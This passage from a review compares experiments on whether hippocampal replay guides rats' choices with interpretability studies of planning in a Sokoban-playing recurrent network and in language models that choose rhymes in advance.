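The results from three of Jadhav and colleagues' rats are harder to explain this way. These rats had learned the W-track while receiving delayed pulses, and the experimenters switched them to ripple disruption on days 9 and 10. Their performance declined, even though they already knew the rule and were used to the pulses. The disruption seems to have affected remembering or choosing. But there were only three rats, and two days of disruption leave time for a gradual effect.

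The tasks may also differ in how much they require the rat to separate similar memories. On the W-track, the rat has to distinguish its latest visit to a side arm from many earlier visits to the same two arms. The two-phase task also requires a recent memory, but the set of arms to remember is new on each trial. If ripples help to keep similar memories separate, rats might need them more on the W-track. An experimenter could test this speculation by disrupting ripples in the same trained rats on both tasks.

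None of these tasks requires much planning, so they provide little evidence about a rat that has to find a way around new barriers. The same is true of Gillespie and colleagues' recordings from an eight-arm maze.

### Disrupting theta sequences and sparing replay

In *Disruption of theta-timescale spiking impairs learning but spares hippocampal replay*, Joshi and colleagues found that replay is not enough for rats to learn the outbound rule, though Jadhav and colleagues' result might suggest that it is. They disturbed theta sequences, which include theta sweeps, and left the activity during pauses alone.

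They targeted the medial septum, a small region that helps set the pace of theta. They used a virus to make certain septal neurons sensitive to light and then, while a rat ran, flashed light at a particular phase of each theta cycle. This added spikes in the hippocampus at the wrong moments. Theta became weaker and the order of firing within a cycle broke down, but each cell kept its place field. Rats in which the virus or the optical fibre had missed the septum served as controls, since they had the same surgery and the same flashes.

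On a new W-track, the rats with disrupted theta learned the inbound part but did not improve on the outbound part over about 300 trials. Their replay during pauses was normal in rate, length and content. Cutting ripples short and scrambling theta sequences both impair learning of the outbound part, which suggests that rats need intact ripples and theta sequences to learn it.

Joshi and colleagues turned the light off for the middle third of each session, but the rats did no better and their theta sequences did not recover. Joshi and colleagues suggest that disrupting the sequences during a rat's first experience of a place has lasting effects on learning. A reviewer of the revised paper suggests more simply that the stimulation may still have been affecting the hippocampus, because theta on the W-track did not fully return to normal when the light was off. The same reviewer had earlier pointed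 out that the rats might have had trouble remembering their last turn rather than learning the rule. Either way, the result supports the event-type claim for theta sequences. It does not show that the rats used those sequences to compare two arms, because the light disrupted sequences of every kind on every part of the track.

It is also uncertain how separate theta sequences and replay are. Liu and colleagues (2023) disrupted input from the entorhinal cortex while rats ran, and this impaired both the theta sequences and the later replay. Their manipulation affected a different pathway from the one used by Joshi and colleagues. They also measured replay during about an hour and a half of sleep, while Joshi and colleagues measured it during pauses on the track and short rests.

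### What ripple-triggered disruption misses

Even a perfect result from ripple disruption would be hard to interpret, because the pulse removes whatever the hippocampus was representing. A rat pausing at a junction might replay the left arm, the right arm and yesterday's goal. If the pulses cut all of these short and the rat then chooses badly, an experimenter cannot tell which loss caused the bad choice, or whether the cause was the loss of something other than replay.

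The pulse also comes late. If replay runs about twenty times faster than a rat moving at 40 centimetres a second, it covers 8 metres a second, so it can travel 20 centimetres in the 25 milliseconds before the ripple ends. That may be enough to show which arm the sequence was entering.

Some replay escapes disruption altogether. *Replay without sharp wave ripples in a spatial memory task* analysed 6,580 replays from three rats over 37 sessions in the arena with movable barriers. Widloski and Foster identified replays by smooth movement in the decoded position, without using ripples, and then checked whether those that occurred while the rats were drinking had coincided with a ripple or a burst of firing. About 24% had coincided with neither, and the figure was still about 20% with a more sensitive test for ripples.

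The rats were almost motionless during these events, and the replays lasted about 270 milliseconds on average, so they were not just theta sequences. The replays were also more common at a random well just before the run to Home, when a rat would be expected to plan its route, than at Home. Ripple-triggered pulses may therefore miss some of the most relevant replay.

If a fifth of replays have no ripple and a rat produces five replays during a pause, the chance that at least one escapes disruption is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%, even if the equipment detects every ripple. The one-fifth figure comes from three rats in one arena, though, and may not apply to other mazes.

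Widloski and Foster also found that ripples tended to occur when replay passed through particular places, regardless of where the rat was sitting. These "ripple fields" were similar in different rats and shifted when the barriers moved. Ripple-triggered pulses may therefore disrupt the replay of some paths more than others without the experimenter knowing. If the ripple field lies near the end of a path, the pulse will arrive after the hippocampus has represented most of that path.

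For these reasons, finding no effect of ripple disruption is weaker evidence against planning than it appears. A harmful effect is also ambiguous unless the disruption is limited to the pause before the choice and the rat has already learned the task.

### Changing what the activity represents

A few experiments have selectively disrupted hippocampal activity according to its content. Igor Gridchyn and colleagues (2020) had rats learn where food was in two environments. While the rats rested and slept afterwards, a computer decoded their hippocampal activity in real time and triggered light to interrupt it only when it matched one particular environment. The rats later remembered the food locations in that environment less well than those in the other. The comparison is very good because each rat served as its own control, and general effects of the light should have harmed both memories.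 But the interruption came long before the rats had to choose, so the result supports the claim that the content matters for storing memories and leaves its role in choice untested.

Nick Robinson and colleagues (2020) stimulated place cells directly. Their mice ran along a virtual track with their heads held still and licked for a reward at a certain place. The experimenters identified cells that fired at the reward site and used finely focused light to activate a few of them while the mouse was elsewhere. The mice tended to lick as if they had reached the reward site. Activating cells that fired at the start of the track did not have this effect.

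This is direct evidence that what place cells represent can change what an animal does. But the stimulation probably changed where the mouse thought it was, and a mouse that licks because it thinks it has arrived has not chosen between two paths. The experimenters also activated cells representing a single place, not a sequence of places leading to it.

Two other groups trained rats to control the content of their hippocampal activity. Chongxi Lai and colleagues (2023) connected the hippocampus to a virtual environment, so that a rat could move through it, or move an object to a goal, by producing the activity for the right place. The rats learned to do both and could hold a representation of a distant place in order to get there. Coulter, Gillespie and colleagues, in *Closed-loop modulation of remote hippocampal representations with neurofeedback*, rewarded rats in a real maze whenever their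 hippocampus represented a distant place the experimenters had selected. The rats had no cue and did not have to go there, but they produced the rewarded representation increasingly often. Most of these events occurred outside ripples, while the rats were still, so a ripple detector would have missed them here too.

Both experiments show that rats have some control over what their hippocampus represents, which planning would seem to require. They do not show that the rest of the brain uses these representations to choose, because it was the experimenters' computer that converted them into the rat's movement or a reward.

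In Hye A Kim's doctoral dissertation, the content of the sequences changed at a more relevant moment, before the run home. In a task much like Pfeiffer and Foster's, CA1 sequences at that point were biased towards the future goal. Silencing the nucleus reuniens, a part of the thalamus that connects the prefrontal cortex with the hippocampus, weakened this bias, but a decoder could still read the rat's position from CA1. This suggests that information about the goal reaches the hippocampus from elsewhere, which would fit the idea that replay partly reflects a goal already set in the prefrontal cortex. The method is still a rather imprecise test of choice, because silencing the nucleus reuniens may impair communication between the two regions in other ways.

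The table lists the strongest claim that each experiment supports.

| Experiment | Intervention | Effect | Strongest claim supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miller and colleagues | Drug silenced the dorsal hippocampus for a session | Less use of the planning strategy | Region |
| *Dorsal, but not ventral, hippocampal inactivation alters deliberation in rats* | Drug silenced the dorsal hippocampus | Subtle changes in deliberation | Region |
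| Kim and Frank | Lesions | Slower learning on the W-track | Region, for learning |
| Pan and colleagues | Ultrasound in people | Worse inference of new relationships | Region, for learning |
| *Hippocampal reactivation of planned trajectories is required for effective goal choice* | Light silenced the hippocampus during decisions | Worse map-based choices | Region, at the moment of choice |
| *Selective suppression of hippocampal ripples impairs spatial memory* | Ripples eliminated after training | Worse memory later | Event type, for storing memories |
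| Jadhav and colleagues | Waking ripples cut short | Worse outbound trials | Event type |
| Fernández-Ruiz and colleagues | Ripples lengthened | Better performance | Event type |
| Joshi and colleagues | Theta sequences disrupted during runs | Worse outbound learning, normal replay | Event type, for learning |
| Deceuninck and colleagues | Waking ripples cut short in trained rats | No detectable change | None; evidence against the timing claim |
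| Gridchyn and colleagues | Replay of one environment interrupted during rest | Worse memory for that environment | Content, for storing memories |
| Robinson and colleagues | Place cells for a reward site activated | Licking away from the site | Content, for behaviour at a place |
| Lai and colleagues; Coulter and colleagues | Rats rewarded for representing distant places | More of those representations | None about choice |
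| Kim | Nucleus reuniens silenced | Weaker goal bias in sequences before the run | None about choice |

None of these experiments combines the timing claim with the content claim, and neither do the lesion and stimulation experiments in the prefrontal cortex.

### The missing experiment

In 2018, Ólafsdóttir and colleagues called for tools that could identify and disturb specific patterns of hippocampal activity more precisely. Gridchyn and colleagues' method comes close to what a decisive experiment would need, but it still has to be used on a rat that is awake and about to choose.

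A rat could run to a junction and wait a few seconds. On arrival, it would hear a sound that signalled which of two goals held food, so it could not have decided earlier. Barriers farther along would determine whether the left or right passage led to that goal, and the experimenters would move them often enough that the rat had to work out the route. While the rat waited, a computer would decode its hippocampal activity every few milliseconds. Light would interrupt only the sequences that represented a path into the left passage on some trials, and only those into the right passage on others.

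The computer would have to recognise a sequence before the sequence ended. Suppose certain cells are five times as likely to fire in a left sequence as in a right one. If left and right are equally likely at first, one spike from such a cell raises the probability of a left sequence to 5/6, or 83%, and a second spike raises it to 25/26, or 96%. If this takes 40 milliseconds, a sequence moving at 8 metres a second will have travelled about 32 centimetres. The barriers should therefore lie well beyond that point, so that the part of the sequence that occurs before the disruption does not show whether the passage is open. The rat also has to wait at the junction, because left and right sequences that began farther back would look the same at first.

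Triggering the light by content would also interrupt replay that occurs without ripples. The experimenters would need to match the two conditions for the number of interruptions, their length and their timing before the run. If a rat replayed the left passage more often, they would leave some left sequences uninterrupted. A third set of trials, with the light delayed until each sequence had ended, would show how the rat chose when its sequences were intact. The experimenters should mix the conditions at random within a session, so that any gradual effect on memory would be the same in all of them.

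If the light itself startles the rat or makes it lose track of where it is, this should happen equally in the left and right conditions. Any difference between the conditions would have to come from the activity the light removed, and the direction of that difference would help distinguish the accounts of replay.

| If replay before the choice... | Left sequences interrupted, left passage leads to food | Left sequences interrupted, left passage is blocked | After the interruptions stop |
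|---|---|---|---|
| helps to form the plan | Fewer left turns | More left turns | Normal choices at once |
| reflects a plan made elsewhere | No change | No change | No change |
| stores memories | No immediate change | No immediate change | Poorer memory of the left passage |
| updates cached values | Fewer left turns, if the update comes in time | More left turns, if the update comes in time | Changed choices for several trials |
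| draws the rat towards whatever it represents | Fewer left turns | Fewer left turns | Normal choices at once |

The trials with a blocked passage are essential for distinguishing two explanations. If a rat is simply attracted to any place its hippocampus represents, interrupting left sequences would always reduce left turns. But if the rat uses replay to find out where a passage leads, interrupting the sequence that runs into a barrier on the left should make it more likely to go left by mistake.

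Decoder errors would make any effect look smaller. Suppose that interrupting left sequences lowers left turns to 40% and interrupting right sequences raises them to 60%. If the decoder mislabels one sequence in five, a fifth of the interruptions will push the rat the wrong way, and the difference will shrink from 20 percentage points to about 12. The experimenters would then need about 270 trials in each condition, instead of about 95, to have an 80% chance of detecting it. Because the rat needs a new layout often enough to keep planning, they would probably have to combine data from many sessions to get that many trials.

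Experimenters could also add a sequence, by activating the cells of the blocked passage in the right order to see whether the rat avoids it, or those of the open passage to see whether the rat takes it. Robinson and colleagues' method can activate chosen cells, but their mice had their heads fixed, and a convincing replay would require many cells to fire in order within about a tenth of a second. Coulter and colleagues' method avoids this problem by having the rat generate the representation itself. But rewarding the rat for representing the left passage may also make that passage more attractive, and the rat would then turn left for that reason.

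If interrupting the left sequences did not change the rat's choices, that would be strong evidence against replay as a guide to choice, provided the recordings showed that few left sequences were completed. Even then, the rat might have compared the passages using theta sweeps. The experimenters could repeat the test by interrupting sweeps, but each one is so brief that the decoder would have very little time to recognise it.

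## The same tests applied to artificial networks

The experiment that could settle whether replay guides choice is very hard to do in a rat, but a similar one takes only a few lines of code in an artificial neural network. Researchers can read the activity of every unit, change any part of it, and run the network again from the same starting state. They have used this access to look for planning in a network that plays a box-pushing puzzle and in language models that write rhyming couplets.

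### Probes, patching and steering

The internal activity of an artificial network at any moment is a long list of numbers, one for each unit. A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to read a variable from these numbers. For each possible answer, the most common kind of probe multiplies every number by a weight and adds up the results to get a score. It then picks the answer with the highest score. Probes correspond to the decoders that neuroscientists use on place cells.

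A probe learns from labelled examples, and if it has enough weights it may memorise them or compute the answer itself from information that the network holds in some other form. In 2019 John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed training the same kind of probe on arbitrary labels as a control. If the probe does well on those too, its success on the real labels reveals little about the network. Another control is to train a probe on the network's raw input and see whether a probe trained on the network's activity does any better. Like shuffle tests in neuroscience, these controls show how well a method performs when there is nothing to find.

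Activation patching replaces part of a network's internal activity with the activity produced by another input, to see whether the output changes. Steering adds a chosen direction to the activity, raising some values and lowering others in fixed proportions. The closest counterpart of both in neuroscience is stimulation. For example, when experimenters activated place cells for a reward site, mice licked in the wrong place. Researchers can also set part of a network's activity to zero, which corresponds to lesioning or silencing a brain region.

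A probe's own weights can be used as the direction for steering. Suppose that two units have activities of 2 and 1. A probe scores "left" by multiplying them by 1 and 0, which gives 2, and scores "right" by multiplying them by 0 and 1.5, which gives 1.5, so it reads "left". Adding the weights for "right" to the activities changes them to 2 and 2.5. The score for "right" is now 3.75, and the probe reads "right". The probe's reading would change even if the rest of the network made no use of these two units, so the test of steering is what the network does next.

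### A network that pushes boxes

In the puzzle game Sokoban, a player pushes boxes around a walled grid until each one stands on a target. The player cannot pull boxes, so pushing one into a corner can make the level impossible to solve. In 2019 Arthur Guez and colleagues introduced a recurrent network that learned to play well from reward alone, without a built-in model of the game or a search procedure. The network runs its layers several times before each move, and researchers call each pass a tick.

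Guez's network also did better with extra time to compute before acting. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) reports that the network's solve rate rose by 4.7% when it received the first view of a level ten times before playing. A planner should benefit from the extra time, but so might a network that applies rules of thumb and needs time to finish applying them.

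Bush, Chung and colleagues (*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, 2025) looked for plans inside a network of this type, with three layers and three ticks per move. They counted the network as planning only if it formed plans, evaluated them by predicting their consequences, and acted on them.

The researchers trained probes to predict, for every square of the eight-by-eight board, the direction from which the agent would next step onto the square and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. Each correct label was one of the four directions or "never", based on what the agent did in the rest of the game. The main probes received only the 32 numbers that one layer held for that square. Each had just 160 weights, so they could hardly have computed a route on their own.

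Most squares play no further part in a game, so a probe that always predicted "never" would usually be right. Bush and colleagues therefore used a score that weights all five answers equally. Probes given the network's activity scored far higher than probes given the board itself.

The decoded arrows tended to join into routes from boxes to targets, and these routes changed from tick to tick. Several routes grew at once, forward from the boxes and backward from the targets. In some levels the network first formed an obvious but blocked route, then replaced it with a longer one. In others it switched a box to a different target. The evidence that the network evaluates its plans is the weakest part of the case for planning, because it consists mainly of examples like these.

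To test the effect of extra time, Bush and colleagues kept the agent still for the first five steps of 1,000 games, which gave the network 15 more ticks. The decoded plans came to match the agent's later moves more closely. This shows that the network was settling on a plan, but the plan could have been a bad one. The number of levels solved is better evidence of improvement. Among versions of the network saved early in training, those with more decodable plans also solved more additional levels when given extra time. This link is only suggestive, because training could have improved both separately.

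The interventions are more convincing. Bush and colleagues designed levels where the agent normally took a short route over a longer one. They added the probe's direction for "never" to the squares on the short route, and its direction for a single arrow at the start of the long route. The agent then solved the level by the long route 98.8% of the time when they changed the final layer's plan for the agent's own movement, and 80.6% of the time when they changed the plan for a box.

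Random directions of similar size produced the long route 27.8% of the time for the agent's movement and 4.1% for the box. The agent's figure varied greatly from one random direction to another, perhaps because almost any disturbance along the short route can knock the agent off it. The box result is therefore cleaner, even though its success rate was lower.

After an intervention, the decoded plan sometimes showed the entire long route, although the researchers had specified only its first step. A network that only stored a list of moves would not be expected to fill in the rest. Stimulating one future step had a similar effect in the networks that Jensen and colleagues trained to test the spacetime attractor.

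### How the network builds a route

Probes show that the network has a plan but not how it makes one. Taufeeque and colleagues worked out much of how a very similar network plans by studying its connections. Each of its three layers has 32 channels, and each channel holds one number for every square of the board. Of the 96 channels, 59 represent parts of future paths. One of them is active at squares from which a box will later move right.

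They tested these labels by repeatedly erasing what the channels had carried over from earlier steps, leaving only what the network could recompute from the latest view. Erasing the 59 path channels lowered the solve rate by 57.6%, and erasing the other 37 channels lowered it by 10.5%. The number of channels does not explain the difference, because erasing 37 randomly chosen path channels still lowered the rate by 41.3%.

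The connections between path channels extend a route one square at a time. If a box is going to move right from one square, these connections add activity for a move right from the next square. Other connections do the same in reverse, starting from the targets. Walls produce negative activity, which spreads back along a route and erases it, so another route can replace it. If there are two good routes for the same box, the one with stronger activity suppresses the other. When Taufeeque and colleagues removed the connections responsible for this suppression, both routes remained active.

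This network meets the definition of planning better than any animal in the experiments described so far. Its connections encode where each move leads, which is part of a model of the game, and it uses them to find a route before acting. The team found the same connections in four other networks it trained separately. Multiplying the route-extending connections by 1.4 let a network trained on boards ten squares wide solve a level forty squares wide.

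The network chooses between routes more crudely. It tends to take the shorter one because that one connects the box to the target first, and it does not seem to calculate how long each route is. The researchers could use this quirk to make it take the longer one.

Their results also show that probes can predict an agent's moves better than they control them. When the team changed the box channels directly, the agent took the alternative action the team had chosen in 86.3% of cases, compared with 82.5% when the team used a probe's direction. For the channels that represent the agent's own movement, the figures were 53.2% and 20.7%. The probes were less effective because they had given weight to channels that only happened to correlate with the plan.

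A network may also start to move before its plan is complete. *Temporal Recurrence Favors Fewer Layers* (2026) applied a similar probe to other recurrent networks that play Sokoban. A two-layer network began with a less complete plan than a four-layer one, but its plan became as complete over the first few moves, and the two solved nearly the same proportion of levels. An incomplete plan before the first move is therefore weak evidence against planning, and the same may be true of rats.

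The evidence from Sokoban would have been much weaker without interventions. Simmons-Edler, Berg and colleagues (2025), in *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*, used methods from neuroscience to study recurrent agents that forage for food and water in a large virtual arena while avoiding predators. They decoded the agents' future positions from the networks' activity to measure how far ahead the agents planned. But an agent that walks steadily towards a lake has predictable future positions whether or not it has planned a route there. They call the behaviour "planning-like", which seems about right for this kind of evidence.

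### A rhyme chosen before the line

A language model produces text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. It can write out a plan before it answers, but it is harder to find out whether it also has plans that it never writes down. Rhyming couplets are a convenient test, because the last word of the second line has to rhyme with the last word of the first. A model could look for a rhyme only when it reaches the end of the second line, or it could choose the rhyme first and write a line that leads to it.

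Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, then Anthropic's small production model. They trained a second network to re-express Haiku's activity as 30 million features, many of which respond to one recognisable thing. When they gave Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", it continued "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active on the line break, before Haiku had written any of the second line.

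When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model tended to end the line with "habit" and changed the words leading up to it. "Like a" fits "rabbit" but not "habit", so the model used a different construction. In a random sample of 25 other poems, they injected features for "rabbit" or "green" instead, and the model ended its line with the injected word in 70% of cases. They also tried a similar intervention at each position in the carrot poem in turn, and it had an effect only at the line break.

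This intervention targets specific content at a known moment before the choice, so it supports both the timing claim and the content claim. No single experiment on replay in rats has supported both.

It is less clear how often the model plans. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. The second network may have missed some of these features, or the model may sometimes improvise. The researchers also note that their examples are cases where their main method of tracing a model's computation worked, and that this method gives satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they try.

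### Rhymes that probes can find but most models do not use

In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) looked for the same thing in the openly available Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 model families. The largest model had 70 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. They trained probes on 1,000 couplets to predict the last word of the second line from the model's activity at the line break, before it wrote that line, and tested the probes on another 200 couplets.

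In the largest model of each family, these probes did much better than probes of the activity at later words, even though those words were closer to the rhyme. The information was also specific to poetry. In ordinary text, probes that predicted the token eight positions ahead, about the average distance to the rhymes in the poems, did no better than guesses based on word frequency.

Ma and Rui then patched the activity at the line break, copying it from one prompt to another that differed only in the last word of the first line, such as "fright" instead of "fear". If the model relied on this activity, the second line should rhyme with the word from the other prompt. They also patched the activity at the last word itself.

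| Model | New rhyme after patching the line break | New rhyme after patching the last word |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 67% | 85% |
| Qwen3-32B | 1% | 76% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 2% | 75% |

These figures come from patching every layer at once. All three models had information about the coming rhyme at the line break, but only Gemma-3-27B relied on it there. The experiment used five pairs of prompts, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but the difference between the models is too large to be due to sampling. In Gemma-3-27B, most of the effect passed through five attention heads, components that copy information from one position in the text to another.

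One explanation is that models copy forward much information that might be useful later. The activity at the line break may contain the sound of "fright" even if no later step uses it from there. The rhyme also depends on a word already in the text, so a probe that detects "fright" can predict "night" before the model has chosen it. Alternation tasks in rats have the same flaw, because the correct next turn depends on the previous one.

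Jacopin (2026), in *Planning or Improvisation?*, found a similar gap between what much smaller models, with 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters, encode and what they use. In one test, he took pairs of poems that differed only in the last word of the third line, and copied all the activity at that line break from one poem to the other. The fourth line took the other poem's rhyme in 11 of 1,260 samples, compared with 4 without the copying, a difference that could easily be chance. The activity at the line break did differ between the two poems, so it encoded the word that had just ended the line.

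In another test, Jacopin steered the models at the line break towards a chosen word. In one model, that word became the first word of the new line in 703 of 720 samples, but the rhyme at the end of the line did not shift towards it. Counting only the lines that contained the chosen word would have made the intervention look successful. Jacopin interprets his results as limiting where Anthropic's finding applies, not as refuting it, which is reasonable given how small his models were.

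### Different criteria for planning a word

A model that doesn't use the line break may still plan. It could represent the rhyme at the last word of the first line and draw on it from there. But patching the activations at that word is hard to interpret, because in the early layers it amounts to replacing "fright" with "fear" in the prompt, and even a model that improvised would then write a different rhyme. A change in the words before the rhyme would be better evidence of planning.

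Hanna and Ameisen (2026) define planning causally in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*. A model plans if it has a representation of a later word that causes it to write that word (forward planning) and also causes it to write earlier words that prepare for it (backward planning). They argue that decoding cannot establish either. If a model always counts 0, 2, 4, 6, a probe could easily predict several numbers ahead, although the task requires no planning.

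Hanna and Ameisen's simplest test uses "a" and "an". To continue "Someone who handles financial records is" correctly, a model has to write "an" because "accountant" comes next. They tested five Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. The two smallest always chose "a". Only the largest chose "an" in more than 80% of the cases that required it.

The researchers then changed the activity of features that represent the planned noun, such as "accountant". Setting these features to zero made "an" less likely where a model had been right, and multiplying them by five made "an" more likely where a model had been wrong. Multiplying random features did not help. The effect shrank greatly when the researchers stopped the noun features from influencing other features, so the noun features seem to promote "an" largely through those other features.

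The couplet tests gave little evidence of planning. When the team replaced the rhyme features at the end of the first line, the larger models ended the second line with the new rhyme about 40% of the time. The words in between also changed, but these changes did not make the new rhyme more likely, because the models produced it just as often after the original wording when the new rhyme features stayed in place. The models seemed to write most of the line with little planning and retrieve the rhyme from the first line as they neared the end.

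*What's the Plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar definition but is much more positive, concluding that even models with one billion parameters plan. The team tested 23 models with up to 32 billion parameters. To change a rhyme from "sick" to "pain", they averaged a model's activity at the end of many lines that rhyme with "sick", did the same for "pain", and added 1.5 times the difference between the two averages while the model read a new line. This steering worked at the last word of the first line in every model. At the line break, it had a pronounced effect only in Gemma2 9B and Gemma3 27B, which agrees with what Ma and Rui found.

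The words before the rhyme also changed. Without steering, Gemma2 9B wrote "Soaring above where true joy will sing". When steered towards words like "light", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light". In a separate test, Maar and colleagues steered models from one answer to another, such as from "eye" to "heart". In all 23 models, "an" became less common and "a" more common, matching the new noun.

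Maar and colleagues disagree with Hanna and Ameisen partly because they set different thresholds for evidence of planning. After steering, a small model can use the article "a" slightly more often but still choose the wrong article most of the time. Maar and colleagues count that increase as evidence of planning, while Hanna and Ameisen also ask whether the model chooses correctly without steering.

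Their tests of couplets also differ. Maar and colleagues removed the first line and the final word of the second, then asked the model to complete what was left. Every model produced the original rhyme more often than chance, so the remaining words must have made it more likely. Hanna and Ameisen left the first line in place and kept steering, which could have produced the new rhyme regardless of the words in between and so hidden a weak effect.

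Maar and colleagues used a more sensitive test, but it could also detect something other than planning. If the first line ends in "night", the second will probably be about darkness too, and a line about darkness may well end in "light" even if the model did not choose that word in advance. Together, the two studies suggest that larger models sometimes prepare for a rhyme, but the evidence for the smallest ones is thin.

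Even successful backward planning in a couplet falls short of what the Sokoban network does. None of these experiments shows a model working out one line ending in "rabbit" and another ending in "habit", then choosing the better line. The planned rhyme is more like a goal code in prefrontal cortex, though in Claude 3.5 Haiku, at least, there is also good evidence that the goal shapes the steps towards it.

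### How the six standards transfer

| Standard | Sokoban network | Rhyme in language models |
|---|---|---|
| Decodable above chance | Yes, compared with probes that read the board | Yes, in the largest model of all three families |
| Present before the action | Yes, and the plan develops from tick to tick | Yes, before the first word of the new line |
| Changes with the goal | Yes, routes depend on the boxes and targets | Yes, but the goal depends on an earlier word |
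| Covers untried paths | Yes, in levels kept out of training | Probably, in newly written couplets |
| Predicts choice trial by trial | Yes | Yes |
| Changes choice when its content is changed | Yes | Yes, but at the line break only in some models |

The first and fourth standards carry over almost unchanged. A probe needs a comparison with chance, just as a place-cell decoder does, and a path counts as untried only if it is new to the network. In Sokoban, researchers can guarantee this by holding levels back from training. Novelty is harder to guarantee with a language model, whose training data may contain a famous couplet many times, so Hanna and Ameisen had a model write new first lines.

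The standards for timing and goals are easier to meet in a network than in an animal. Researchers know exactly which computation comes before which word or move, although the network may still have settled on its choice earlier than they expect. They can also change one word of a prompt, or one target on a board, and keep everything else identical, which is harder with a rat because it returns to the same maze with the experience of its previous run.

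Thousands of trials are also easy to collect from networks, which helps with predicting individual choices. But this standard is less independent of the first one in networks than in rats. A place-cell decoder is trained on the rat's position while it runs, so a match between its output and the rat's next choice is separate evidence. The Sokoban and rhyme probes were trained on what the network went on to do, so a probe that works at all already predicts choices. Meeting both standards should therefore not count as two separate pieces of evidence.

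Networks differ most from brains on the sixth standard, because changing one planned route or word takes little effort in a network. But researchers can also push a network into states that it would never enter by itself. Hanna and Ameisen, for instance, multiplied the new rhyme features by seven. A strong push may show that a direction can control the output without showing that the network normally uses it. Patching is safer because it copies activity that the network produced itself, but it may copy more than the rhyme unless the two prompts are nearly identical.

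Du and Chung (2026) report in *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* that designing a good intervention also takes more insight than training a probe. They gave a team of AI agents the research question from the Sokoban experiments and a trained network, but not the published findings. On average, the agents rediscovered 75.8% of the findings. They were better at finding plans with probes than at intervening to change the network's behaviour, and they did not discover that the network searches from both ends. The underlying models may have been trained on the original paper, but other research systems built on the same or similar models recovered less than 20% of the findings.

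The clearest warning for neuroscience from artificial networks is that probes can decode information the network does not use. In Llama-3.1-70B, the activity at the line break meets the first five standards reasonably well. It predicts the coming rhyme, appears before the line, varies with the rhyme the poem needs, and does so for new couplets. Yet replacing this activity changed the rhyme only 2% of the time. A neuroscientist with equally good recordings from a rat would be tempted to conclude that the rat was using the recorded activity to choose.

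An unused signal does not rule out planning. Llama-3.1-70B does not use the copy of its rhyme at the line break, but it gets the rhyme from the word before the break. Likewise, a rat whose replay had no effect on its next choice might still plan in some other way. A signal that one model does not use can also be essential in another, as the signal at the line break is in Gemma-3-27B, so a result from one task or species may not apply to another.

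The same caution applies to evidence from more capable models. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* introduces a method for translating a model's internal activity into ordinary English. At the start of a couplet's second line, the translation of Claude Opus 4.6's activity showed a plan to end the line with "rabbit". This extends the earlier finding from Claude 3.5 Haiku to a much stronger model, and the translation is far easier to read than a list of features. But the method is still a form of decoding, and *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say* cautions that the translations can contain false claims and vary with the layer. To show that Opus 4.6 relies on the plan, researchers need to replace "rabbit" in the model's activity at that point and see whether the rest of the line changes to fit.

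## Where the comparison between brains and networks misleads

It is much easier to decode a route or a rhyme from a network than to show that the network relies on it, and an analogy with rats does not provide the missing evidence. Even if replay-like activity is evidence of planning in rats, finding similar activity in a network does not show that the network plans.

Researchers still dispute whether replay guides a rat's next choice, which weakens the comparison's premise about rats. *A unifying account of replay as context-driven memory reactivation* favours a memory-based explanation and points out that replay can focus on salient events and avoid routes the animal has just taken.

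Evidence that rats plan can be useful without being conclusive. Igata and colleagues conclude in *Prioritized experience replays on a hippocampal predictive map for learning* that rats replayed an efficient path before they used it and needed this replay for the new behaviour to become stable. Planning is also plausible because rats can find their way around new barriers and need the hippocampus for map-based choices. This evidence is about rats, so it does not make planning more plausible when similar activity appears in a network.

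The activity is stronger evidence of planning the more often it occurs with planning than without it. For illustration, suppose that sequences leading to the goal occur before 60% of the choices a rat plans and 20% of those it does not. Seeing such a sequence then triples the odds that the rat planned. If a network produces these sequences 60% of the time whether or not it is planning, seeing one does not change the odds. Two signals can therefore look identical and still differ in value as evidence.

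### Experience replay

Sometimes brains and networks share only a term, as with "replay". In reinforcement learning, where a program learns from rewards, "experience replay" is a training procedure. *Self-Improving Reactive Agents Based On Reinforcement Learning, Planning and Teaching* (Lin, 1992) describes a program that records each step's situation, action, resulting situation and reward, then repeatedly presents these records to its learning algorithm as if the steps were happening again. Lin used replay because a program that learns from each step only once wastes experiences that may be rare or hard to obtain. The paper appeared two years before Wilson and McNaughton's recordings from sleeping rats, and it treats learning a model for planning as a separate technique.

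Research on hippocampal replay and on experience replay in artificial networks began independently, according to *Learning offline* (Roscow, Chua and colleagues, 2021). The comparison with the brain became prominent when DeepMind introduced the deep Q-network (DQN), which learned to play Atari games from screen pixels. *From Pixels to Actions* (Kumaran and Hassabis, 2015) called the network's experience replay "neurobiologically inspired" and likened it to the fast reactivation of recent experiences in the hippocampus. The network played much worse when its designers disabled experience replay.

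DQN stored its most recent million steps and drew from them at random, as Roscow and colleagues explain. Each draw has about a one-in-a-million chance of being followed by the step that came next in the game, so the draws do not trace a path. The order is deliberately random because successive steps in a game resemble each other, and a network that learns from them in order tends to overwrite what it learned earlier. *Replay in Deep Learning* (2021) notes that random sampling also remains common in networks that learn to classify images and other data, although the brain replays memories selectively.

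Hippocampal replay is mostly sequential, perhaps because the brain has less time for replay than a computer does. In the simulations in *Modeling the function of episodic memory in spatial learning*, reverse sequences spread information about reward more efficiently than random replay when the agent could replay only a few experiences. A computer can usually replay many more.

A more important difference is when replay has its effect. Experience replay changes a network's connections during training. Once DQN has finished training, it computes the value of each possible move directly from the current screen, so deleting its stored steps would not change how it plays. If prospective replay guides a rat's choice, blocking that replay should change what the rat does next.

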